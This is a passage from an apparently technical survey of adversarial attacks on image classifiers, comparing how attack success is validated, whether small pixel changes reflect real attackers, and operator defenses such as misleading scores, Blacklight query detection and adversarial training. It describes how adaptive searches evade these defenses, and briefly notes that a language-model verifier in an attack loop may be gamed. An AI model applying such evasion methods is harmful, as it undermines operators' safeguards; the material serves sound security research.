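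Automatic measures are cheaper than surveys, but they can contradict each other. Song and colleagues used two of them on pictures made to fool Swin. The first measures how similar each picture is to its original, and MCGAttack scored higher (0.94) than ASA (0.78). The second, called FID, compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, with lower numbers meaning a closer match. ASA did better on FID, with 60.6 against 75.6. Both results make sense because ASA changes the scene but produces something like an ordinary photograph, whereas MCGAttack keeps the scene and adds noise that ordinary photographs don't have. A paper could make either method look more natural by reporting only one of these numbers.

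### Who should check the pictures?

People are the best judges of whether a label still applies, but they are slow and often disagree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two judges agreed on the validity of only 68 to 76 percent of the house-number pictures, depending on the tool. The study dropped the disputed pictures, which removes the most doubtful cases and can inflate a tool's validity score. For example, the judges agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet pictures and accepted six of them, which gave Sinvad a score of 60 percent even though both judges had accepted only 30 percent of all its pictures.

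Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the pictures in the training set, and rejects any new picture that the network rebuilds badly. Overall, their verdicts matched people's 78 percent of the time. On DeepXplore's digits, however, one validator accepted all 18 pictures that people had rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people had accepted. On ImageNet, both validators accepted everything, including four Sinvad pictures that people had judged invalid. The validators measure how unfamiliar a picture looks, so a gray background can count against a readable digit. They also don't check the label, so a clear picture of a 1 passes even if it started as a 5.

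A language model that accepts images, like the verifier in ASA, can compare the altered picture with the original and detect that the object has changed. This takes seconds, so the tool can run the model on every candidate.

Using the verifier inside the search, however, creates repeated chances for it to accept a bad picture. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one in ten pictures whose label has changed. If the search produces five such pictures, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. ASA also passes the verifier's feedback on rejected pictures to the model that writes the next instructions, which may teach that model to satisfy the verifier without fixing the real problem.

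A sensible approach is to have a language model filter candidates during the search, then have people judge a random sample of the final successes without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample should include some unaltered pictures to show how often people misread those. These judgments can also be used to correct the reported success rate. If the reported rate is 94 percent and people find that one in ten of the successes changed the image's true label, the corrected rate is about 85 percent.

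### Do small pixel changes describe real attackers?

Even a carefully measured rate may describe an attack that nobody would bother to make. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be imperceptible, and found no convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the license plate. Knocking over a stop sign always makes a car miss it and takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas the stickers that Wang and colleagues tested against real cars rarely worked.

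Attackers can often choose their starting picture as well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the simplest attack is to submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Tests that allow only small changes rule this out, because they give the attacker a starting picture that the model classifies correctly.

They also showed that a defense may give little protection outside the limit it was built for. They tested what was then the leading defense for handwritten digits, which had held up well against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. The digits stayed readable, but finding an error took a median of only six queries. When they instead used a search to alter the background pixels, the model got every digit wrong.

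Apruzzese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying how attackers behave, and say that most use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which its phishing detector had been unsure. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the others they examined used decades-old tricks.

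This evidence has gaps. The company's pages were only those that its detector was uncertain about, so they would not include an attack that made it confidently wrong. They were also web pages rather than photographs. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. Their argument also depends on the cost of an attack, and agents that write and run attack scripts, like Dreadnode's, have since reduced the expertise an attacker needs.

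Their criticism of how researchers measure expense and effort is harder to dismiss. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model alone, although in practice it is part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries.

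The main reply is that small pixel changes were never meant to represent real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues say that the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy treated them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. A small enough change cannot alter an image's correct label, so researchers don't have to hire 220 people to check it. Different groups can also apply the same limit and compare their results.

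A success rate measured under a small cap on changes to the picture is also a lower bound on the rate without a cap. If a tool fools a model on 80 percent of pictures with a cap of 0.05, an attacker with the same access and no cap can do at least as well, because they can still choose small changes. A low success rate under a small cap is only weak reassurance, since the model may still fail on larger changes, as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did when Hsiung and colleagues changed the colors, light and angle.

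Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 critique but disagreed with part of it. His co-authors argued that a defense that causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them on many models. On this view, the right choice of model depends on how often attacks occur. For one defense, adversarial logit pairing, the break-even point was 7.1 percent. If attackers using the tested method supplied less than that share of the inputs, the undefended model would make fewer mistakes overall.

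## What can the operator do against the search?

An automated search needs informative answers, enough queries, and a model that misclassifies some images close to ordinary pictures. An operator can return less information, return misleading scores, detect the search while it runs, or retrain the model to leave fewer errors to find. Each defense has some drawback for ordinary users, and none stops every method described so far.

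### Returning less information

The simplest defense is to return only the label, so that the tool cannot compute a margin and has to use a label-only method. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the NES attack, one with scores and one with only labels. Both aimed for a chosen wrong class and could change each pixel by at most 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the version with scores needed a median of 1,961 queries and the label-only version 6,447. On ImageNet, the version with scores needed a median of 10,213 queries, while the label-only version finished fewer than half of its runs within 100,000.

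Newer label-only methods have removed much of the advantage of hiding the model's scores, at least against a tester who will accept any wrong label. DPAttack, for example, fooled a ResNet-50 on most pictures within 100 queries. Hiding the scores is still a serious obstacle to targeted searches, which seek a specific wrong label.

Returning only labels also makes the model less useful to customers who use scores for legitimate purposes. A moderation team might want to send every picture that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to a person for review, which it cannot do with labels alone.

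As a compromise, the operator can round the scores it returns. Suppose a small change to a picture moves the correct class from 0.622 to 0.619 and its nearest rival from 0.301 to 0.304. The margin has fallen from 0.321 to 0.315, but a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.62 and 0.30 both times, so the tool cannot detect the progress. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that cutting scores short in this way easily defends against score-based attacks, but they do not test it. Rounding probably hurts gradient estimation most, since that depends on tiny differences in scores. Square Attack makes large changes whose effects would often still show after rounding, and any tool can switch to a label-only method.

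Query limits stop only long searches. The scene-editing attack ASA and the search against Jev often needed only about ten queries. No operator could set a limit that low for ordinary customers. Facebook, for instance, let users upload 1,000 images at once in an album (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*). An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, or send a single image prepared on a substitute model.

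### Adding random noise

An operator who has to return scores can make them less reliable. The simplest way is to add random noise to the picture before the model classifies it or to the scores afterwards.

Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.02, and each response has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the tool compares two responses, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. That is more than three times the real improvement, so the tool judges the change correctly only about 61 percent of the time.

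The tool can reduce the effect of noise added to the model's responses by querying each picture repeatedly and averaging the results. The mean of k independent responses has 1/√k as much noise as a single response. With 100 queries per picture, the noise in the difference between two pictures' averages falls to about 0.007, and the tool judges the change correctly more than 99 percent of the time. This takes 100 times as many queries. Noise therefore increases the number of queries a search needs but doesn't prevent the search, and it works best together with a limit on queries.

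Noise also causes mistakes on ordinary pictures. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, added noise of 0.01 per pixel to 1,000 unattacked pictures that a WideResNet-50 had classified correctly. The network then misclassified 2.6 percent of them.

### Dashed Line Defense

If the operator alters the scores by a fixed rule, averaging repeated answers doesn't help the attacker, because the same picture always gets the same misleading answer. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a method from 2022, reversed the slope of the margin so that a better adversarial image looked worse. But an attack tool can counter this by searching for higher margins instead of lower ones. When Fu and colleagues let Square Attack switch direction whenever it stopped making progress, the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under attack fell from 73.4 to 22.2 percent. With a second version of AAA, which bends the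 margin into a wave, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 36.8 percent.

Dashed Line Defense (DLD) is meant to mislead a search in both directions. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If the true margin L lies a distance d above the start b of its interval, DLD reports one of two values:

upper: b + hτ + (1 − h)·d

lower: b + hτ − h·d

As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the upper line and rises on the lower one. DLD splits each interval into narrow strips and switches between the two lines from one strip to the next, so the tool cannot determine which line a response came from. The margins here are differences between the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, so they can exceed 1.

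Fu and colleagues used τ = 6 and h = 0.3, with strips 0.12 wide. With those settings, a random search might go like this:

| Picture | True margin | Reported margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.6 | 5.02 | starting point |
| First trial | 4.5 | 0.45 | keep |
| Second trial | 4.0 | 0.60 | reject, although it is better |
| Third trial | 5.0 | 0.30 | keep, although it is worse |

The first trial misleadingly looks like a great success, so the tool then rejects a real improvement and accepts a picture that is further from causing an error than the one it started with.

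Fu and colleagues tested Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries and a cap of 0.05 on the change to each pixel. They tried the standard attack and three adaptive versions, which reversed direction or sometimes accepted apparently worse images. The table gives each network's accuracy under whichever version lowered it most. They used only images that the undefended network classified correctly before the attack.

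| Network | No defense (%) | Random noise of 0.02 (%) | AAA, wave version (%) | DLD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 53.1 | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 53.8 | 41.5 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 73.0 | 56.3 | 81.4 |

DLD did best on all three networks, beating random noise by about 8 to 13 points. But none of the adaptive versions averaged repeated responses, so the figures for noise may be too favorable.

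Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the standard search, even with unlimited queries. For a version of DLD that picks the upper line at random with probability p, the search succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

Here ε bounds how far one step can move the margin, and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. If one step can move the margin by 3, the limit rises to 1 in 2. The proof also assumes that the margin starts at τ or higher. The standard Square Attack still beat DLD on 27.7 percent of the WideResNet-50's pictures, so the tests are a better guide than the formula's limit for small steps.

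DLD never changes the winning label and takes almost no computation, but it can badly distort the reported confidence. If only two classes had appreciable scores, reporting a true margin of 4.5 as 0.45 would lower the confidence from 98.9 percent to 61.1 percent. A customer who sends low-confidence images to a person for review would then send many of them unnecessarily.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

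Javeri and colleagues choose the misleading scores by solving an optimization problem for each picture. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) takes the model's true probabilities ŷ and looks for altered probabilities ỹ that

minimize ⟨∇ₓf(x), ∇ₓf̃(x)⟩

subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ, with ỹ a valid set of probabilities.

Here f is the true margin between the top two classes, and f̃ is the margin the tool calculates from the returned scores. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. In the earlier three-pixel example, the true gradient was (2, −3, 1). If the returned scores implied a gradient of (−1, 2, 0), the sum would be −2 − 6 + 0 = −8. A tool using this false gradient to lower the margin would brighten the first pixel and darken the second, which would raise the true margin.

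The constraint limits how much the probabilities can change in total. Changing 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 gives a total change of 0.12 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.24, which is within the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set.

The exact problem is circular because the false gradient depends on the scores that GCD is solving for. GCD avoids this by using the original model's Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's raw score changes with each pixel value. If the solution gives a different class the highest probability, GCD swaps that probability with the original top class's, so the predicted label never changes.

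Javeri and colleagues gave each attack up to 1,000 queries per picture. The table shows success rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a ResNet-18.

| Attack | No defense (%) | Noise on scores (%) | AAA (%) | GCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, per-pixel cap | 99.4 | 64.1 | 43.4 | 30.7 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 limit | 87.8 | 21.0 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Bandits, per-pixel cap | 98.0 | 47.7 | 38.1 | 28.1 |
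| SignAttack, per-pixel cap | 99.0 | 38.8 | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| BruSLeAttack, few pixels changed | 79.8 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 38.6 |

When Square Attack with a per-pixel cap still succeeded on the defended model, it took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended model. Most of these successes were probably images whose classification flipped before the search needed much guidance, which no change to the scores can prevent. GCD was less dominant on ImageNet, where the same attack on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 succeeded 33.8 percent of the time against GCD and 26.7 percent against AAA.

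GCD mostly rotates the gradient rather than reversing it. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the false gradient differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. For small random changes, the chance of misjudging whether a change helps is this angle divided by 180 degrees, so the tool misjudges about 15 percent of them. The bias persists from query to query, so averaging repeated answers cannot remove it.

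Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten responses and succeeded on 24.0 percent of pictures. The other tried to exploit patterns in the defense, for example by reversing direction when it stalled, and succeeded on 30.1 percent. Both did worse than the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 33.8 percent, assuming that all three worked under the same per-pixel cap. GCD uses no randomness, so averaging wastes queries on identical answers and is hardly a test of the defense. The study did not include an attack designed specifically against GCD, and its resistance to one is unknown.

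GCD made classification about 15 percent slower and changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, the largest change among the five defenses for which Javeri and colleagues report this figure. The change exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, probably because GCD rescales the probabilities after solving the problem. GCD also requires the model's gradients, which an operator who rents the model may not have, while DLD requires only its scores.

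Neither defense protects against an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD neither helps nor harms against such label-only attacks, and the same must be true of GCD because it also leaves every label unchanged. A well-informed attacker is therefore likely to respond to misleading scores by switching to a label-only method, which may need more queries but works as well as it would without the defense.

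### Recognizing the search

In most searches, the attacker sends many slightly different versions of one picture, while ordinary customers usually send unrelated pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using this difference to detect attacks. But comparing every new picture with all earlier ones is slow. Li, Shan and colleagues found that comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others took 23 minutes on a six-core server.

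Their detector, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round each pixel value to a coarse level, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Write all the values in one long line and slide a window along it, 20 values wide for small pictures and 50 for large ones.
3. Turn the contents of each window into a number with a one-way hash function, which nobody can easily run backwards. A secret random value makes the results unpredictable to outsiders.
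4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows of 20 consecutive values. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so two nearly identical pictures share most of their fingerprint. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and finding a match takes about the same time no matter how many the operator has stored.

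Blacklight detected five attacks on four models in every run. On ImageNet, it flagged HopSkipJump after an average of 7 queries and the Boundary Attack after 48. It recognized and rejected at least 94.9 percent of attack queries on ImageNet, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The 2019 detector had recognized fewer than 2 percent of attack queries on CIFAR-10, because it cleared its memory after each alarm on the assumption that banning the account would end the attack. Attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded against it 78 to 100 percent of the time.

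#### False alarms

Li, Shan and colleagues report that Blacklight raised false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary test pictures. Those pictures were unrelated to one another, unlike frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues mixed camera stills with other harmless pictures and attack queries. In their ImageNet tests, an average of 42 percent of the queries Blacklight flagged were harmless, mostly camera stills. When they tuned Blacklight to remove the false alarms, it caught 54 percent of the attack queries, down from 91 percent.

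Lowering the threshold of a detector that looks for similar queries catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that this conflict is fundamental to such detectors, and derive upper limits on how many attacks they can catch. Reducing Blacklight's threshold from 25 matches to 15 raised its false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.74 percent. Rejecting a query harms a customer much less than closing the account, so an operator should close accounts only after repeated alarms.

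#### Looking at the whole sequence

Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms by also checking how the scores change over time. For each group of similar pictures, they track the score of the class that the model gave to the first one. Camera stills might give 0.81, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.83, with no clear pattern, while a search might give 0.62, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.44 because each step builds on the last. The Ljung–Box statistical test shows whether later scores depend on earlier ones. The operator can run it even if customers receive only labels.

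With this extra check, only 6 percent of the flagged queries on ImageNet were harmless, and the detector still caught essentially all the attack queries. It may do worse on a camera whose view changes steadily, such as one watching a street at dusk, because those scores could drift too. The detector also needs at least 15 similar queries to run the test, and it took an average of 45 to detect an attack on ImageNet. Many ASA searches would be over by then, and their redrawn backgrounds might not look similar enough to raise an alarm.

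*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attackers have defeated Blacklight and other detectors of this kind. The paper presents a detector that links each new picture to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. A search tends to spread out from one picture, move to a better one and spread out again, while ordinary queries do not. The strongest adaptive attack in the paper's tests succeeded 77.6 percent of the time against Blacklight and 4.1 percent against the new detector, which raised false alarms on 0.04 percent of queries. That is a large improvement, but Blacklight also did well in its developers' own adaptive tests.

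#### When the answer itself is an alarm

A content filter has another source of warning, because each attempt that it classifies as banned can count against the sender. Debenedetti and colleagues call these flagged queries and write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a query that the filter catches. A caught query may lead to a suspended account, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) also lists rate limits, blocking and human review as possible consequences.

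Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries in label-only attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each picture's original class as the banned one. The table gives median counts.

| Method | Target size of the change | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 8/255 per pixel | 328 | 244 |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
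| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |

If each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged query adds a dollar for a replacement account, the RayS search costs about $244, of which 33 cents is query fees. A score-based search that starts from a banned picture is even more conspicuous, because the filter flags every attempt until the first success. This argument applies only where some answers are suspicious in themselves. The operator of a service that names animal species has no reason to suspect a user whose pictures keep getting the label "cat".

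Detectors also cannot stop an image that an attacker has already perfected on another model, because the attacker submits it in a single query. The 2019 detector's designers therefore proposed combining detection with defenses against transfer, such as adversarial training.

### Retraining the model

Adversarial training tries to remove the errors themselves. Its usual form, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

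min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

J is the training loss, y is the correct label and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is an attack in which the trainer searches, for each picture x, for the change δ within the budget ε that causes the highest loss. The trainer can use gradients for this search because it has the whole model. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The two steps alternate throughout training. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, one update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

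The protection lasts after training and does not depend on hiding anything, so it works against label-only searches and can also weaken transferred images. It is far from complete, however. RobustBench is a public ranking of models by their accuracy under attack. Its most commonly reported test, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), uses CIFAR-10 and lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that includes Square Attack.

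A 2019 model in RobustBench's collection gets 59.5 percent of pictures right under this test. The leading model in early 2021 got 65.9 percent, and by 2024 the best got about 74 percent. The best model therefore still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under attack, including the few it gets wrong even without an attack. These figures come from running attacks, not from proofs, so a stronger attack could lower them. The RobustBench maintainers invite researchers to submit one.

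The main drawback for ordinary users is lower accuracy, even when no one is attacking. In tests by Hsiung and colleagues, the ResNet-50 trained on pixel noise was 13.7 percentage points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures than the ordinary one. The loss can be much smaller on easier tasks. The leading CIFAR-10 model of early 2021 still classified 91.1 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

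Fu and colleagues add that adversarial training often gives poor protection against attacks that were absent from the training. This is because the inner search in the training objective covers only changes no larger than ε, so the model isn't directly trained to handle anything else. A rotation that a person would hardly notice might move the edge of an object across a pixel and raise the pixel's value from 0.2 to 0.8. That change of 0.6 is about 19 times the RobustBench cap. A redrawn background is even further from anything the training covered, which helps explain ASA's success against adversarially trained networks.

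An operator can add other changes to the inner search, such as the worst rotation within 30 degrees or the worst combination of color settings. The model then learns from those pictures too, but the operator has to choose each family of changes in advance and run the extra training. This is practical for rotation but much harder for edits that a language model can invent during the attack.

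## Why do small changes defeat vision models?

Adversarial training reduces the number of errors a search can find but has not eliminated them, and researchers still disagree about why these errors exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, favor one explanation but acknowledge that none is widely accepted. Several explanations could be true at once. Some fit errors caused by pixel noise, while others fit errors caused by a new background or a slight shift.

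### Many small effects adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest explanation, that small changes to many pixels add up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results to get a score. If a picture has n values and the weights have an average magnitude of m, changing every value by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by ε·m·n.

A 224-by-224 color picture has 150,528 values. If each value has a weight of size 0.001, changing every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.004. Choosing the directions therefore moves the score nearly 400 times as far, with the same size of change to each value.

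Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate. Changing every pixel by 0.25, in whichever direction increased the classifier's error, raised that rate to 99 percent. Training neural networks on digits with random noise barely helped. These networks still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial digits, compared with 17.9 percent for a network trained on adversarial images.

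If small effects add up across pixels, images with more pixels should need less change per pixel to cause an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports this pattern in image sets designed to isolate the effect of resolution. On one set, the average squared change per pixel needed for an error fell from 0.00067 at a resolution of 64 to 0.00004 at 400. If these resolutions are pixels per side, the larger images have about 39 times as many pixels, so the total squared change more than doubled.

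However, having many pixels does not by itself make a classifier fragile. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, the change needed to flip a linear classifier has an ℓ2 norm of about

|w·x| / ‖w‖

Here w·x is the score and ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is 0.388 in the example above. The classifier is fragile only when an ordinary picture's score is small compared with how far a small coordinated change can move it. A picture with a score of 1 flips after a change of about 2.6, or less than 0.007 per value. But if the task is to tell all-white pictures, with every value at +1, from all-black ones at −1, and every weight is +0.001, a white picture scores 150.5. Flipping it takes a change of 1 to every value.

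Deep networks also aren't linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding where a network's response bends along a line between two pictures. The response bent more often towards an adversarial image than in a random direction, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. This is good evidence that a network is not linear between the two pictures. But small effects can still add up despite the bends, as long as most of them keep pushing the response the same way.

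### Useful but fragile patterns

The addition argument does not explain why a network gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of the patterns help to classify ordinary pictures. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture.

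Suppose a faint pattern has a value of +0.2 in cat images and −0.2 in dog images. Training rewards the network for using the pattern because it separates the classes. But an invisible change to an image can shift the value by 0.5, so an attacker can lower a cat image's value to −0.3, which counts toward "dog".

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained models on pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels:

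1. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and change it slightly so that an existing classifier answers "dog".
2. Label the altered picture "dog", although people still see a cat.
3. Repeat this for the whole training set and train a new model on the result.
4. Test the new model on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary test pictures that each model classified correctly.

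| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would get 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images right. The last row is the most surprising, because a model that had learned only what people see would have called every cat a dog. The new model must have learned something from the faint changes that also helps it classify ordinary pictures.

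This would also explain transfer, since different networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabeled pictures. The kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial images from the original model.

#### The published replies

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) checked whether the altered pictures also contained faint traces of robust features. After training on the randomly labeled pictures, a linear model that used only robust features got 23.5 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, so such traces could account for part of the 63.3 percent. Goh compares the 23.5 percent with 88 percent, but that is the ImageNet result. When all pictures in a class were given the same wrong label, the linear model got only 6.8 percent right, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found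 no sign that robust features contributed there.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. With the change to each pixel capped, these images fooled the original network 98.6 percent of the time. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for standard adversarial images. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with them, the new model classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7 percent when the experiment used standard adversarial images.

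Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The model had to tell nearly white pictures from nearly black ones, and 10 percent of the training labels were wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early avoided the problem, so overfitting, or memorizing accidents in the training data, can also make a model vulnerable to adversarial images.

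In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that both kinds of error exist. They said they had meant only that fixing a model's bugs would not be enough while it still relied on fragile patterns. Eric Wallace had suggested that the new model was learning by copying the old one. The team replied that copying would help on ordinary pictures only if the copied patterns were useful there.

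#### Which errors are more common?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often attacks exploit fragile patterns rather than bugs. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. An adversarial image that also changes the copies' answers probably exploits a pattern they all learned, while one that barely affects them probably exploits a bug specific to the original network.

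Many of the attacks that succeeded with very small perturbation budgets exploited quirks, while most of those with larger budgets exploited shared patterns. Attacks based on quirks were also less stable. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label 95.1 percent of the time. Images designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9 percent of the time, and 85.7 percent went back to the correct label. An attacker whose image must still fool the model after being photographed or resized therefore has good reason to exploit shared patterns.

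Crawford and colleagues also weakened a claim by Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported that ordinary training on a dataset meant to contain only robust features produced a fairly robust model. When Crawford's group repeated the experiment and attacked the model with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, it classified 2.0 percent of images correctly, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained model. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile patterns.

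*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small parts of features people also use to recognize animals, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Features that share dimensions

Research from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This causes interference, where activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others.

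For feature j, the reading is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vⱼ·vᵢ is the overlap between the two directions. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. Suppose an attacker raises 100 other features by 0.05 each, and each overlaps with "dog" by 0.1. The "dog" reading rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing in the picture looks more like a dog. This is the addition argument again, applied to features instead of pixels.

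Gorton and Lewis tested the proposal on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image network, so they examined ResNet-18 models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each layer's activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoder described the activity of adversarially trained models better, which suggests less superposition but does not measure it directly.

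*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, again from artificial networks. In 1,000 attempts, no adversarial examples were found when each class had its own dimension. Attacks on networks whose classes had to share dimensions closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps. The rate at which attacks transferred between two networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as the training data pushed them towards the same arrangement of features.

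The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced vision transformers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a layer of only a few numbers. The overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well when the layer had two numbers (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). The two-number network also classified only 58.7 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial images, but nobody has yet shown how much it contributes in a normal classifier.

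### How close every picture is to a wrong class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured in how many independent directions pictures can vary while a network still assigns them to one class with more than 90 percent confidence. They generated these pictures by starting from random noise and using gradients to change it until the network was that confident. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20.

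On this account, each class region fills so much of the space of possible pictures that every picture is close to every wrong class. CLIP had equally large regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, but even the most robust networks had regions that extended in about 250 directions.

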